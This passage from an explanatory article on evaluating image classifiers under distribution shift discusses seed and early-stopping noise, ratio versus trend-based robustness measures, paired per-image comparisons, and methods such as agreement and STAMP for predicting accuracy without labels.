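With three runs each, which is common in this literature, the test would miss a true gain of 0.5 points between a third and nearly half of the time. The formula also treats σ as known, so a team that estimates it from a handful of runs needs one or two more.

These figures come from a ResNet-18, and other networks may vary more or less. For a rough comparison, Ponnock's three fine-tuned transformers labelled 39.3%, 38.3% and 39.6% of the sketches correctly, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Part of that spread is chance, because the 100 classes have only about 5,000 sketches, and three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If 0.7 were right, detecting a given gain would take about six times as many runs as the last column of the table gives.

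The rule for stopping a run can add much more noise than the seed alone. Ponnock stopped training once ordinary accuracy had stayed flat for 25 passes through the data. Under this rule, three attention-transfer runs that differed only in the seed stopped after 145, 220 and 290 passes. They trailed their fine-tuned counterparts by 5.8, 3.2 and 1.8 points in the robustness score. When Ponnock let the same three runs finish their 300 passes, the gaps fell to 0.4, 0.1 and 1.1 points.

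Ponnock also calculated 95% intervals by resampling the test images. The intervals for the first and last early-stopped gaps, 4.5 to 7.0 points and 0.7 to 2.9 points, don't overlap. Such intervals account for chance in which images were sampled but not for differences between training runs, which were larger here.

### Ratios and distances from a trend

Ponnock calls the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy "effective robustness", a term that Taori and colleagues introduced for the distance from a baseline trend. The two measures can rank the same networks differently. Suppose three ordinary networks lie exactly on the invented trend from the first section, which divides the odds of a correct answer by six.

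| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Distance from the trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |

The three networks are equally robust by the distance, but the ratio doubles from the weakest to the strongest. So a method that only makes networks more accurate in general will usually seem to make them more robust when robustness is measured by the ratio.

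This happened in Ponnock's data, where the ratio rose with the number of passes before training stopped (correlation 0.978) across fifteen attention-transfer runs. Twelve of those runs had an extra penalty that makes the attention maps more varied. When Ponnock replaced the ratio with the distance from a trend fitted on the probit scale, the correlation became negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which networks set the trend. Longer training raised shifted accuracy, but by less than the trend predicted from the rise in ordinary accuracy. For two of the three seeds, the early-stopped attention-transfer network moved ahead of the fine-tuned one.

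The distance also has weaknesses, since it depends on which familiar test set and which networks are used for the fit. Ponnock's fits used at most 24 networks with ordinary accuracies between 82% and 89%, a narrow base for a trend. Networks with equal ordinary accuracy rank in the same order under both definitions, and Ponnock bases the main conclusions on such comparisons. Readers can calculate either measure if a paper reports both accuracies.

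### Comparing results image by image

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which images a network gets wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a network's answers on the clean and altered copies of each image and sort the images into five states: still right, newly wrong, newly right, wrong with the same label, or wrong with a different label. The loss of accuracy is the share newly wrong minus the share newly right. A fall from 80% to 70% could mean that 10% of the images turned wrong and none turned right, or that 18% turned wrong and 8% turned right, which would make the network much less predictable.

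Wei and colleagues used these links to choose which images to put through an expensive physical test. They applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each image and ranked the images by the average probability the network gave to the correct class. They then examined the network's performance on photographs of the same images, displayed on a screen or printed. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the network's confidence on the clean image instead gave 58% and 36%.

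Swapping scores between images of the same class removed most of the benefit, so the scores carry information about individual images, not just their classes. The ranking was close to chance under the harshest print conditions. Wei and colleagues found less consistent gains when they used the linked answers to predict a network's overall performance, because the gains depended on the quantity predicted and the method used for comparison.

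Sketches, renditions and ObjectNet photographs have no clean originals, so this design doesn't carry over to them. Researchers can still compare two networks on the same shifted images. Let b be the share of images that only the first network gets right, c the share that only the second gets right, and n the number of images. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error from the choice of images is

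√( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose that b is 10.5%, c is 10% and there are 50,000 sketches. The difference is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.2 points, compared with 0.31 if each network had been tested on its own random sample of sketches. The difference would count as statistically significant, but only for these two networks, since two training runs of the same recipe often differ by as much.

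### Predicting accuracy without labels

Users' images rarely come with labels, so several methods try to predict shifted accuracy without them. One relies on agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same label. In 2022 Baek and colleagues observed that when accuracy on shifted images follows a line against accuracy on ordinary images, agreement follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of photographs and 40% of sketches, and another pair on 90% and 60%. For both pairs, the odds of agreement on sketches are one sixth of the odds on photographs. If the same ratio holds for accuracy, a network with 85% accuracy on photographs has odds of 5.67 there and 0.94 on sketches, which gives a predicted accuracy of 49% on sketches.

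*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy for the four that did best overall. The threshold method sets a confidence level on ordinary images and uses the share of new images above it as the predicted accuracy. The invariance method measures how often a network gives the same label after an image is changed slightly. The transport method compares the predicted labels on new images with the true label frequencies on ordinary ones.

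| Test set | Agreement | Threshold | Invariance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.986 |
| ObjectNet | 0.973 | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.845 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.859 | 0.885 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.838 | 0.961 | 0.846 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.197 | 0.503 | 0.818 | 0.530 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | −0.513 | 0.668 |

The figures for the ImageNet test sets cover 109 published networks, and the best method varies by test set. The simplest version of the agreement method applies one rising line to every network, so it ranks the networks by ordinary accuracy. Its high correlations on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet are therefore unsurprising, and Yu and colleagues don't include ImageNet accuracy alone among the methods they compare. Agreement does badly on ImageNet-A, where the trend bends sharply, and on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues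 found no clear line. All ten methods also did poorly when a misleading cue dominated. For instance, networks that have learned to link blond hair with women are confidently wrong about blond men, and in that case high confidence predicts errors.

STAMP needs no shifted images at all. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, take 2,000 pairs of ImageNet validation images from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes. A network turns each image into a list of class probabilities, and the score is

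STAMP = 1 − SV / AV

where SV is the average squared distance between the two lists for same-class pairs and AV is the same average for different-class pairs. The score is near 1 if a network treats images of one class alike and separates the classes well. Across 27 networks, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet and 0.911 on ImageNet-R. After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were 0.949 and 0.700. Mahbub and Biswas did not test ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch.

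Because the score ignores the shifted images, it gives the networks the same order for every shift. It can match the true order on two shifts only if those orders resemble each other. For correlations of 0.984 and 0.911, the rank correlation between accuracy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R must be at least

0.984 × 0.911 − √( (1 − 0.984²)(1 − 0.911²) ) = 0.82

The same formula, applied to the correlations that control for ImageNet accuracy, gives a lower bound of 0.44. If the figures are right, networks that do better on household objects than their ImageNet accuracy suggests also tend to do better on renditions. The bound is uncertain because the estimates come from only 27 networks and the preprint reports the same figure as 0.935 in its text and 0.949 in its table. The networks may also differ in pretraining data, which is known to help on several shifts at once.

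Mahbub and Biswas tested how well STAMP and performance on the original hospital's labelled images each predicted the ranking of 44 chest X-ray networks on other hospitals' images. They measured performance by how reliably a network scores sick patients above healthy ones. On the three main external datasets, STAMP's rank correlations were 0.855, 0.851 and 0.844, slightly lower than the 0.861, 0.869 and 0.887 for performance on the original hospital's images. Agreement between networks, which had worked well on ObjectNet, had an average rank correlation of only 0.32 over those three datasets and a fourth.
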